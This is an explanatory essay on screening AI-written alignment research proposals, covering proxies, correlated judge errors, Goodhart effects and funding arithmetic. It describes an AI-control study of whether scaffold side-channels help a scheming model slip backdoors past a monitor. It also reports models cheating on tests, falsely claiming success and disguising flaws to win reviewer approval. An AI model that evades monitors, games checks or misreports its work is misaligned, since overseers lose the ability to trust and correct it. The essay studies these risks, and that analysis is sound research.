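# How to screen AI-proposed alignment research directions when results are slow or impossible to check

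## Why alignment proposals are hard to check

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems grow more capable. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides this work into experimental work, conceptual work, and direct changes to a particular model, because each kind needs something different before AI can take it over. A *research direction* is a line of work, larger than a single experiment, that could take months or years of effort. A *proposal* is the written case for a direction or a method, made before anyone has done the work. AI systems can now write proposals far faster than anyone can carry them out, so someone has to choose among them, usually long before results could show whether the choice was right.

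*TASTE*, a paper by Baig, Joren and Benton on whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, includes a proposal written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It concerns AI control, the branch of safety research that tries to keep a model harmless even if it is working against its developers. In a typical control set-up, the developer runs the model inside a scaffold, software that passes the model's work to a monitor, which can flag it, send it back for another attempt or refer it for an audit. Researchers test the set-up by giving attackers its written specification and having them attack it. But a model working inside the scaffold might pick up information that the specification leaves out, such as delays, traces of repeated attempts and hints of which model is doing the monitoring. The research question is whether any of this information helps an attacker.

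The plan was to have a model hide backdoors in code under three conditions. It would get only the specification in the first, the specification and transcripts of its own earlier work in the scaffold in the second, and the scaffold's exact settings in the third. If even the exact settings did not help, the side effects would not matter for this kind of attack. If the transcripts helped, the researchers would remove one clue at a time to learn which ones to hide. The weakest point Opus 4.6 identified was that a real schemer (a model that secretly pursues its own aims) would gather clues gradually, while the model in the experiment would get them all at once. Opus 4.6 added a live variant to test whether this difference mattered.

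This proposal reads well and may well be good, but it would be hard to show that it was worth pursuing. Baig and colleagues' proposals were for a fellowship in which two people work for four months, so they could measure the gap in attack success between the conditions in that time. Nobody could tell from that result whether the gap would be the same for a future model that schemes unprompted, or whether those months would have done more good if spent on other work.

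*Ground truth* is the real outcome that a judgement could be scored against, and it is unavailable for the questions that matter most here. A proposal is *sound* if it would do what its author claims once someone carried it out, whether or not it persuades a reader. A *screen* is any procedure that decides which proposals get further effort before their real outcome is known. The scaffold proposal had already passed several screens. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote eighty drafts. A grader model kept the best of every four, an AI agent with some human guidance picked three of the remaining twenty, and another model chose among ten rewrites of each. One of the scores that guided the agent measured how much a draft looked like proposals by human researchers, which is a reasonable proxy for quality but not a direct measure of soundness.

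### Time, missing systems and danger

The most obvious obstacle to checking alignment proposals is that the work takes a long time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Michelson and Morley published experimental evidence against it in 1887, but Einstein did not publish special relativity until 1905. Alignment researchers probably cannot wait that long, and even a short project can fall behind the models it studies. METR, an independent research organisation, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A four-month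 project that began in July would have ended with three newer models in existence.

Waiting does not help researchers check claims about systems that nobody has built. Researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, as Bowkis and colleagues note, and those models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something plainly deceptive. A method that works on them may fail on other models. The failure could also be sudden. If a new model learned "gradient hacking", which means steering its own training to protect its aims, every earlier result that assumed this was impossible would no longer hold.

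Some direct tests are also too dangerous to run, such as giving a powerful model real power to see whether it abuses it. A wrong hypothesis in physics wastes time and money, and later work usually exposes it, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a mistake in alignment might be discovered through a misaligned system already in use.

Developers do get some feedback from real misbehaviour, which qualifies this last argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused some of the training of its latest models while it hardened its research environments and widened its monitoring. The harm was bearable, and the company learned something about its current systems. But the proposals that most need checking concern later systems whose accidents would do too much harm for developers to learn this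 way.

A proposal can face one of these obstacles without facing the others. Building better tools for reading a model's internals could take years without endangering anyone. The scaffold study is quicker, but the scheming model it concerns may not exist yet, and no laboratory would choose to release one into a real deployment. The distinction matters because more agents and computers can shorten a wait but do not make a future model available for inspection.

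### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How hard a task is to check also depends on the kind of judgement it calls for. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum, taking the basic distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical theorem, has clear criteria of success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer correct, though people are very good at it. A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which includes deciding, as screening requires, whether individual directions are worth pursuing.

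When reviewers systematically make the same error, adding more of them doesn't correct it. Suppose each reviewer's score is the proposal's true quality plus a shared bias *b* and independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging *n* reviewers' scores reduces the noise to σ/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. If σ is 1 point and *b* is half a point, averaging a hundred scores reduces the noise to 0.1 points, but the result is still off by about half a point. A larger panel would mostly make people more confident in that biased score.

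Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement of research directions is biased in this way, not just noisy. Their evidence comes largely from the history of science, in which whole fields rejected well-supported ideas or spent enormous effort on fruitless ones. These episodes show that experts can be wrong together, but not how often this happens, and the many bad ideas that experts rightly ignored are much less well recorded.

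Their argument about AI-written work is stronger because it does not depend on historical anecdotes. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models also make mistakes that a human colleague would rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming and save it as `scheming_test.py`, a filename that could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

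A single proposal usually mixes several kinds of task. In the scaffold study, writing the monitoring code is close to crisp. Judging whether a batch of transcripts is a fair substitute for long experience inside a scaffold is fuzzy. Someone would then have to decide how much the result should change what a company spends on hiding its monitors, and no later event would clearly correct a bad decision.

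### Measuring proxies instead of the target

Capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, is easier to check. A developer trains a model, runs it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model takes misaligned actions, but they cannot safely observe this in advance. So they measure proxies, such as behaviour in staged tests, signals from inside the network, the results of deliberate attacks, or the effect of a technique on a weaker model. They then have to judge what the proxy implies about the system they care about, and that judgement is imprecise.

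A coding benchmark is also a proxy, since developers want useful code. But if a model scores well and codes badly, it will annoy its users within days, and the developer will hear about it. There may be no sign of a problem for a long time when a model passes every honesty test and deceives people only in situations no test covers.

Some alignment problems come close to the capabilities pattern, because public benchmarks exist for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and revise experiments with little human direction. The paper uses failures of this kind because benchmarks can show whether a fix worked, and contrasts them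 with hard-to-supervise problems such as overseeing a system more capable than its overseers. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and presents the benchmarks as measures of common failures. A model could do perfectly on ten known kinds of failure and still have an eleventh. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising. It is also hard to design any metric for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

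Researchers can make up for weak proxies by collecting many of them only if the proxies fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% prior chance that a model is scheming, and that a harmless model always passes each of ten tests while a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.02%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on one false assumption and would pass any model, the same ten passes lower it only to about 2.5%, which is roughly a hundred times higher. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of shared failure when many AI-written papers share a theory of how models behave, or come from agents with the same weights and training data.

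### Cheap proposals and scarce judgement

OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. In September the company announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to make such measurements and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic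 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. These figures cover AI research of every kind, and safety work received only about 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing in one sample week in July.

AI has taken over much less of the work of choosing what to research. OpenAI reports that people still judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Human review already became the bottleneck for software at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one stage of a process is limited by the time the other stages take. If a team spends a fifth of its time writing proposals,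 making that step instant speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. Proposals are also harder to check than code, because a reviewer can run code.

*TASTE* started with 80 drafts for each of the 45 questions in its final set, and 135 of those 3,600 drafts survived. Baig and colleagues had four researchers each spend two and a half hours on every batch of fifteen survivors, for a total of 90 hours of expert time. At the same rate, all 3,600 drafts would have taken 2,400 hours. Carrying out just the 135, with two fellows working for four months on each, would take 90 person-years.

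Someone will still have to judge which results from today's models are evidence about later ones, even if agents soon make experiments so easy to run that nobody needs to choose among them. Running every experiment is already plausible for some problems. The agents that Chen and colleagues built train a model for about half an hour on a single chip and then check the benchmark result, which works because a benchmark exists. Agents also still need help on longer tasks. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

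Researchers can screen proposed directions in several ways. The most familiar is judgement, in which experts, or AI models in their place, read a proposal and score it. In the builder-breaker method, one side proposes an alignment scheme and the other looks for a plausible case in which it fails. In critique, an AI model points out flaws for a person to check. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A proxy experiment is a small, quick test whose result researchers take as evidence about a larger question they cannot test now. Forecasters can put a probability on a direction's outcome before the work begins. A conditional market lets people bet on that outcome and refunds the bets if a stated condition, such as someone funding the direction, is not met.

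## Is judging an alignment proposal easier than producing one?

Screening lets people benefit from proposals they could not have written, provided they can recognise a sound one. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, built a strategy on this condition in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that people need only an AI system that is capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, not a complete solution. Leike found it "a lot easier" to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one, and he wondered what the best of 1,000,000 ideas from a future language model would look like.

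He repeated the claim that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he suggested that AI could generate most alignment work while people focused on evaluating it. Checking is not always easier than making. For instance, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discusses this exception but claims that checking is easier in academic research, including alignment research.

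In the discussion under his first essay, Leike distinguished a strong version of the claim from a weak one. In the strong version, people can tell all the good proposals from the bad, or at least never accept a bad one. He cared much more about *precision* (the share of accepted proposals that are sound) than *recall* (the share of sound proposals that are accepted), because a developer can make up for poor recall by generating more proposals. If the strong version were true, training a model on human ratings might be enough. Leike thought it was probably false, but he did not rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

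The weak version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Leike was optimistic about this version, but even if it is true, evaluators could still accept too many unsound proposals.

### Selecting for approval

Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers, doubt that human judgement is reliable enough to train AI for alignment research. Josh Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, summarises their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a model trained on their judgement may repeat their mistakes. Judging a proposal might be only slightly easier than producing one. Clymer's example is the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, over how abruptly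 AI would overtake people. Both made reasonable points, and many observers could not tell who was right.

In response to Leike's essay, Wentworth objected that selecting proposals that look promising also selects those that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. He also argued that only a tiny fraction of all the ten-page documents that would convince a reviewer would be correct, because correctness is an additional, demanding condition.

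Another participant put illustrative numbers on the argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents contain a promising alignment proposal and 2¹⁰⁰ of those proposals would work. A promising document picked at random would work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Picking the best of a million samples adds about 20 bits of selection, since a million is roughly 2²⁰, but those bits don't reduce the 100-bit gap if the choice is based only on appearance. Even if a leading researcher could rule out all but 2¹⁵⁰ of the documents after five years of study, about 10¹⁵ of the remaining ones would fail for every one that worked.

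This argument applies equally to human authors, who could also write any of those convincing, wrong documents, yet few people would conclude that almost all human alignment research is persuasive nonsense. Authors do not pick documents at random, and someone trying to find the truth will write from a small and unusually good subset of the possible documents. We therefore can't infer much from the number of convincing, wrong documents until we know how the author works and what the author is rewarded for. If a model's reward depends on a quick review, fooling the reviewer is probably easier than doing good work. Good work may become the easier route when the review is long and well-informed critics point out holes, but nobody knows how long the review of an alignment proposal would have to be.

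### Judging the work and judging its author

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. Someone checking a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how it was peer reviewed. Most judgements mix the two. A detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent is also assuming that the suspect could not have invented so much consistent detail, and if that assumption is wrong, the alibi is much weaker evidence.

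A reader of proposals makes similar assumptions. When a human author is frank about a study's weakest point, it suggests that the author has thought hard about the study. Claude Opus 4.6's scaffold proposal was also frank about its weakest point, but the process that selected it partly rewarded resemblance to human proposals. That weakness may be real and important, but the frankness is weaker evidence that the rest of the proposal was carefully thought out than it would be from a human author.

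Leike also argues that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals even with AI assistance, they will struggle to adopt good proposals from other people. Carlsmith replies that people often have process evidence about a colleague. They may have good reason to think that the colleague is trying to do good research rather than to please them, and so will make mostly honest mistakes. They have less of this evidence about a model, so they have to rely more on the text itself.

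Researchers can gather process evidence about models by studying how their behaviour generalises. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. But a scheming model could answer honestly at the levels it knows people can grade, and even without scheming, the step from 2 to 3 may differ from the step from 1 to 2. Researchers could also use tools that read a model's internals to check whether it is trying to deceive them.

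### Why conceptual work is harder to evaluate

How much reviewers must rely on process evidence depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith describes three. In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a metric improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask vaguer questions about whether an experiment was useful and how to interpret it, but they have a good record of eventually agreeing. He credits this to repeated contact with experimental data and to formal methods such as mathematics. Neither helps much in "conceptual research", where people think and argue until they come to a view and have no result to check it against.

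His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. He also includes some alignment research, such as threat models, theories of agency, overall safety strategies and schemes that nobody can test yet. He thinks much of the rest, which he calls *empirical alignment research*, resembles normal science, so he is more hopeful about evaluating it.

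Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people have to evaluate it before they can test it, however abstract or concrete the ideas are. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it does not count because physicists could check its predictions. Research can also stop being conceptual, as some ideas about deceptive models did once there were models to test them on. For screening, the definition also covers a proposed two-year experiment that will eventually produce data, because a funder choosing today has only the argument for it and the results of earlier work.

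Experiments also depend on conceptual judgement. Suppose two groups measure how fast nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger. One gets 1 millisecond, the other gets 10, and both get the same result when they repeat the experiment. The conflict is resolved only when someone notices that the first group measured how fast the messenger leaves the gap between cells, which can happen before the cells reabsorb it. Carlsmith can fairly answer that this explanation is testable once someone suggests it, but the person reviewing a proposal may have to be the one who suggests it. That person can usually check a missing assumption that an AI reviewer points out, but has nothing specific to check if the AI reports that nothing is missing.

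Wentworth thinks evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have precise formulations of what they study, which alignment lacks. His critics answered that a good formulation is easier to recognise than to invent. Cryptography gives some support to both views. An attack on a cipher is easier to recognise than to devise. But cryptographers spent decades discovering which attacks a cipher had to resist before they could judge one such as AES, the current standard, and they still have no proof that it is secure. Judging looks less easy relative to producing once the work of learning how to judge is included.

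Carlsmith leaves open whether AI will be worse at conceptual work. Feedback on it does not have to wait for experiments, and he already found the models of 2025 better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. He hopes researchers can automate empirical work first and use it to test ways of evaluating conceptual work.

### Whether AI errors are harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research, even if no model is scheming. The first is optimisation for approval. The paper cites impossible coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and on which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results are good evidence that models will mislead people when a task is too hard, but weaker evidence that they can do so undetectably, since these cases were detected.

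The remaining errors can also be harder to spot without being more numerous. If a draft has fifteen errors that reviewers would catch and five that they would miss, and training on approval removes the fifteen, then all the remaining errors are hidden, but the same five would have survived review anyway. AI work is worse if training also turns visible errors into hidden ones, perhaps by teaching the model to word a weak step so that nobody questions it. That could well happen, because training on approval rewards a model for disguising a flaw just as it does for fixing one. People who write for referees and funders have the same incentive, but developers apply it to models much more directly.

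The second reason is that models make unfamiliar mistakes. Reviewers can learn to look for a revealing filename, so this problem should shrink as they gain experience with a particular model, though it may return with the next one. Some mistakes are also much harder to see. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might be able to tell that it is being tested from wording in an AI-written test that no human reviewer would think to check.

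The third reason, that similar agents tend to repeat each other's errors, matters more for a collection of proposals than for any single one. Human researchers share assumptions too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. We would need a direct comparison to know how much more alike the models' errors are than those of human researchers.

A larger volume of research contains more errors in total and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. But a laboratory does not have to read everything its agents write. It could have an agent pick out the most important work, but then it would have to trust that agent's judgement, as the paper points out. Reading a random sample avoids this problem but leaves most of the good proposals unread.

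The last reason is that solutions for systems far more capable than people may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. A cautious screen can reject any proposal its reviewers don't understand. On Leike's reasoning, this is acceptable as long as some sound proposals remain understandable, since poor recall only means generating more proposals. But if every sound solution is beyond human understanding, the screen will reject them all. This is less of a worry for the research Carlsmith has in mind, which is at the level of the best human experts.

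### No worse than the people they replace

Clymer thinks AI research can be good enough even if human reviewers can't verify all of it. If agents are as capable as human researchers and try about as earnestly to do their job, the situation is no worse than if people had done the research. The agents can be somewhat sycophantic, as long as they are no more so than the people they replace.

He would train such agents on how they reach conclusions. Graders would score whether an agent updates on evidence and identifies important uncertainties, using questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Several agents, trained under slightly different conditions, would then research and debate the important decisions. The graders need to recognise good reasoning, even if they don't know the right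 answer to any of these questions.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands that AI research be free of errors, since human research is not. But Clymer's conditions assume that many of the problems Bowkis and colleagues worry about are absent. An agent trained on approval might have no secret aim and still fail his test because it is more sycophantic than a human researcher. He accepts that models may be very sycophantic by default, and that developers would have to show that theirs are not and won't become so as their tasks get harder. A few agents trained differently also provide less variety than a field of independent researchers.

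In the discussion of Clymer's post, critics said that by "slop" they mean work with flaws so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle flaws will find them, insofar as people can identify such flaws during training. For flaws people cannot identify, he has to rely on that training generalising.

### What would count as evidence

Wentworth and his critics agreed on one source of their disagreement, which is whether improving the evaluator steadily improves the results or achieves little until the evaluator is almost perfect. In principle, researchers could test this by giving reviewers different amounts of time and help while a model optimises its proposals to win their approval. If the share of unsound proposals they accept falls steadily as the reviewers improve, that would support Leike's view, while a very small fall would support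 Wentworth's. To run the test, somebody would already have to know which proposals are sound.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing such cases from tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, and from research completed after a model's training data ends. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Clymer proposes withholding the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 from a model's training and seeing how much of it the agents could rediscover.

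Rediscovery would show that agents can do the research, but Clymer treats the accuracy of their reports as a separate question. One of his critics doubted that a good record on known cases would answer it, because a model might be able to tell questions that people can grade from original research that they cannot, and be careful only with the first. The critic thought that preventing this would require withholding so much knowledge that the model could no longer help with many kinds of research.

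## How a screen's errors determine what gets through

If sound proposals are rare, a screen can be right about most proposals and still pass mostly unsound ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI-written proposals are sound, and a screen passes 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The screen is right about roughly 90% of the proposals. But it passes 16 sound proposals and 98 unsound ones, so only 14% of what gets through is sound. The 98 are its *false positives*, and the four sound proposals it rejects are its *false negatives*.

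The same calculation is easier to reuse in odds. The pool starts with 20 sound proposals to 980 unsound, or 1 to 49. A sound proposal is eight times as likely to pass as an unsound one, so a pass multiplies the odds by eight, giving 8 to 49. This multiplier is the *likelihood ratio*. It would have to exceed 49 for a passing proposal to be more likely sound than unsound.

Nobody knows the real figures for alignment proposals, but *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured comparable rates for machine learning in general. Twelve models read papers submitted to a leading conference, with the results removed, and judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They passed 91.8% of the proposals that conference reviewers had scored highly for soundness and 74.0% of those with low scores. The likelihood ratio is only 1.24, so such a screen would raise the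 share of sound proposals from 2% in the invented pool to 2.5% among those that pass. When the models were instructed to reject anything that was not clearly strong, the two rates fell to 36.2% and 19.9%. The share would then be 3.6%, and the screen would lose about 13 of the 20 sound proposals.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, which makes their scores an imperfect standard. Twelve researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and the models still passed 64.8% of those the researchers called unsound. "Sound" here means only that the experiment is well designed, and a well-designed experiment can still be useless for alignment.

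A screen's false-positive rate also depends on who writes the proposals. When Ho and colleagues put severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 good proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Yet under the ordinary prompt it passed 35% of the proposals with low reviewer scores, whose flaws were presumably less blatant. A generator could learn to avoid only the blatant flaws. If generators learn to get 30% of unsound proposals past the invented screen, 294 pass alongside the same 16 sound ones, and the sound share of passing proposals falls to 5%.

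Presentation is probably the easiest thing for a generator to improve. In *IdeaTaste*'s (2026) blinded expert review, AI-written proposals came closest to recent human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success.

### Screens that fail together

A second screen helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would pass on average 12.8 of the 16 sound proposals and 9.8 of the 98 unsound ones, raising the sound share to about 57%. But the second screen may make many of the same errors as the first. If it passes 60% of the first one's false positives, about 59 of them survive, and the sound share rises only from 14% to about 18%, while about three more sound proposals are lost.

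The 60% implies a correlation of 0.56 between the two screens' errors on unsound proposals. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same average correlation among the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they picked the better of two answers to a prompt. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

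If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel gives about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. This is 1.4 for those three models, and about 3.5 for a panel of ten smaller open models whose errors had a correlation of 0.21. Adding judges soon stops helping much, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

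Models from different companies still often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate type of system for scoring work, and chaining the two gained little.

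Weaker judges make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel on the same questions. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. None of these experiments used research proposals, so they are a reason to measure shared errors in a proposal screen, but their figures may not carry over to one.

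Shared errors also limit how much researchers can learn about a model from many papers. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers that find no scheming all assume the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model has learned to play. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers would find no scheming even in a model that schemes, together they can shift the odds of scheming by at most a factor of ten. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would not raise that limit.

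Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal such a dependence. For example, if you toss two coins and record whether they match, you have three outcomes. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, though someone has to know about a dependence to include it in the map.

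Correlation also matters when a funder chooses several proposals. If each of ten proposals has a 14% chance of being sound, the funder can expect 1.4 sound ones on average, whether or not the proposals are correlated. But the chance that at least one is sound is about 78% if they are independent, and only 14% if all ten rest on the same idea and are either all sound or all unsound.

### What ranking gains

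Many screens rank proposals instead of passing or failing them. Suppose that the judge's scores and the proposals' true quality are jointly normal, with correlation *r*. For two proposals drawn at random, the difference in score and the difference in quality are also jointly normal with correlation *r*, and the judge orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. By a standard result, the probability of this is

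1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

It is 50% when *r* is 0 and 100% when *r* is 1. A proposal that scores *s* standard deviations above average has an expected quality *rs* standard deviations above average. The expected top score among *n* proposals is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 2.5 for *n* = 100, so the best-scored of 100 proposals has an expected quality about 2.5*r* standard deviations above average.

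Baig and colleagues report pairwise accuracies of 60% for the best model and 77% for human researchers, which correspond to correlations of about 0.31 and 0.75. The table uses these figures to illustrate the expected gain in quality over a random draft, in standard deviations.

| Drafts to choose from | Judge with 60% accuracy | Judge with 77% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
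| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The better judge would need only about 30 drafts to match what the weaker judge gains from a million. This is a problem for any plan that relies on generating a vast number of ideas, because better judgement helps far more than extra drafts. If the best 2% of drafts are sound, as in the invented pool, the top-scored draft of 100 would be sound about 40% of the time with the better judge and 9% with the weaker one.

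These figures are probably too generous. The two accuracies measure agreement with researchers, not true quality, and the pairs had a clear gap in score, which makes them easier to order than random pairs. The formula also assumes that drafts are independent. If they all come from one model and resemble each other, a standard deviation may be a very small difference in quality. The most fragile assumption is that the errors are normally distributed, because it matters most for the highest-scoring proposals.

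### When more selection stops helping

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) treat a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and ask what happens to quality as people select for higher scores. If both are normally distributed, extreme values are so rare that a very high score most likely combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error, so more selection keeps improving quality. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score nearly always comes from an enormous error.

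*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this. Suppose that quality *V* has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error *X*, and that *X* is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. Then as the threshold *t* rises, the expected quality of what passes, E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*], approaches E[*V*], the average of the unselected pool. The paper also proves that if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of what passes grows without limit as *t* rises.

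An invented case shows the rise and fall. Let quality have a standard deviation of 1, and let the judge's error usually have a standard deviation of 1 too. For one draft in a thousand, though, the judge is hopelessly confused and the error is a hundred times as large. Choosing the top-scored of 10 drafts gains about 1.1 standard deviations of quality, and choosing from 100 gains about 1.7. With 1,000 drafts the gain falls to about 1.4, and with 10,000 it almost vanishes, because the winner is nearly always a draft that confused the judge. (This error is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it behaves that way over this range.)

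Capping the score can help. In the same case, if every score above 4 counts as 4 and the funder picks at random among the drafts that reach it, choosing from 10,000 drafts gains about 1.8. However, the cap prevents the judge from recognising an exceptional proposal. The funder could instead stop at 100 drafts, but would need to know roughly where the gain peaks, and can't tell that from the scores alone.

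There is little evidence about the tail of reviewers' errors on alignment proposals. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, trained to predict human ratings of text. One model's scores for 16,000 short chatbot texts looked roughly normally distributed. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary text, but earlier experiments had found that quality declines when developers optimise hard for high scores from such a model. Kwa and colleagues think this decline occurs because error and quality are not independent.

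If a judge's errors depend on a proposal's quality, selection can fail even when the errors have no heavy tails or overall bias. In one example, a judge makes no errors about very good or very bad proposals, but makes large, normally distributed errors about those within one standard deviation of average. A score of 6 could come from a proposal six standard deviations above average, which practically never exists, or from a middling one that the judge badly overrated. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to middling proposals. A commenter on the 2023 essay raised a more worrying possibility, that experts may judge ordinary proposals well but fail completely on text written to manipulate them, and strong selection might lead to such text. Dependence can also help, since some of the best work, such as a formal proof, is unusually easy to check.

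### Weighing the two errors and funding in stages

How strict a screen should be depends on what happens after a proposal passes. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is sound, *B* the benefit if it is, *C* the cost of carrying it out and *H* the expected harm from relying on it if it is unsound. Funding it is worthwhile when *pB* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*. At *p* = 14%, *B* has to be about seven times *C* if *H* is zero, and nearly seventy times *C* if *H* is ten times *C*.

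*H* is small for an exploratory project whose results others will check, because a false positive mostly wastes a few months. *H* could be enormous if a developer would deploy a model because of the result. The same proposal might therefore deserve a small grant long before anyone should rely on it.

Leike tolerated false negatives because a developer can generate more proposals. At the average rates that Ho and colleagues measured, a developer using the strict prompt would need about 2.5 times as many drafts to get the same number of sound ones through, which takes little extra work. But some models rejected far more proposals than average. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 under the strict prompt, so generating more drafts wouldn't help. It also wouldn't help with a particular kind of proposal if the screen rejects every proposal of that kind.

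A funder can also pay for a short pilot before deciding whether to fund the full project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full project takes eight person-months and a sound one is worth fifty. At *p* = 14%, funding the full project outright loses about one person-month on average. If the funder first adds a one-month pilot that 80% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones pass, and funds only those that pass, the average becomes a gain of about 2.3 person-months, because most of the unsound projects end after a month.

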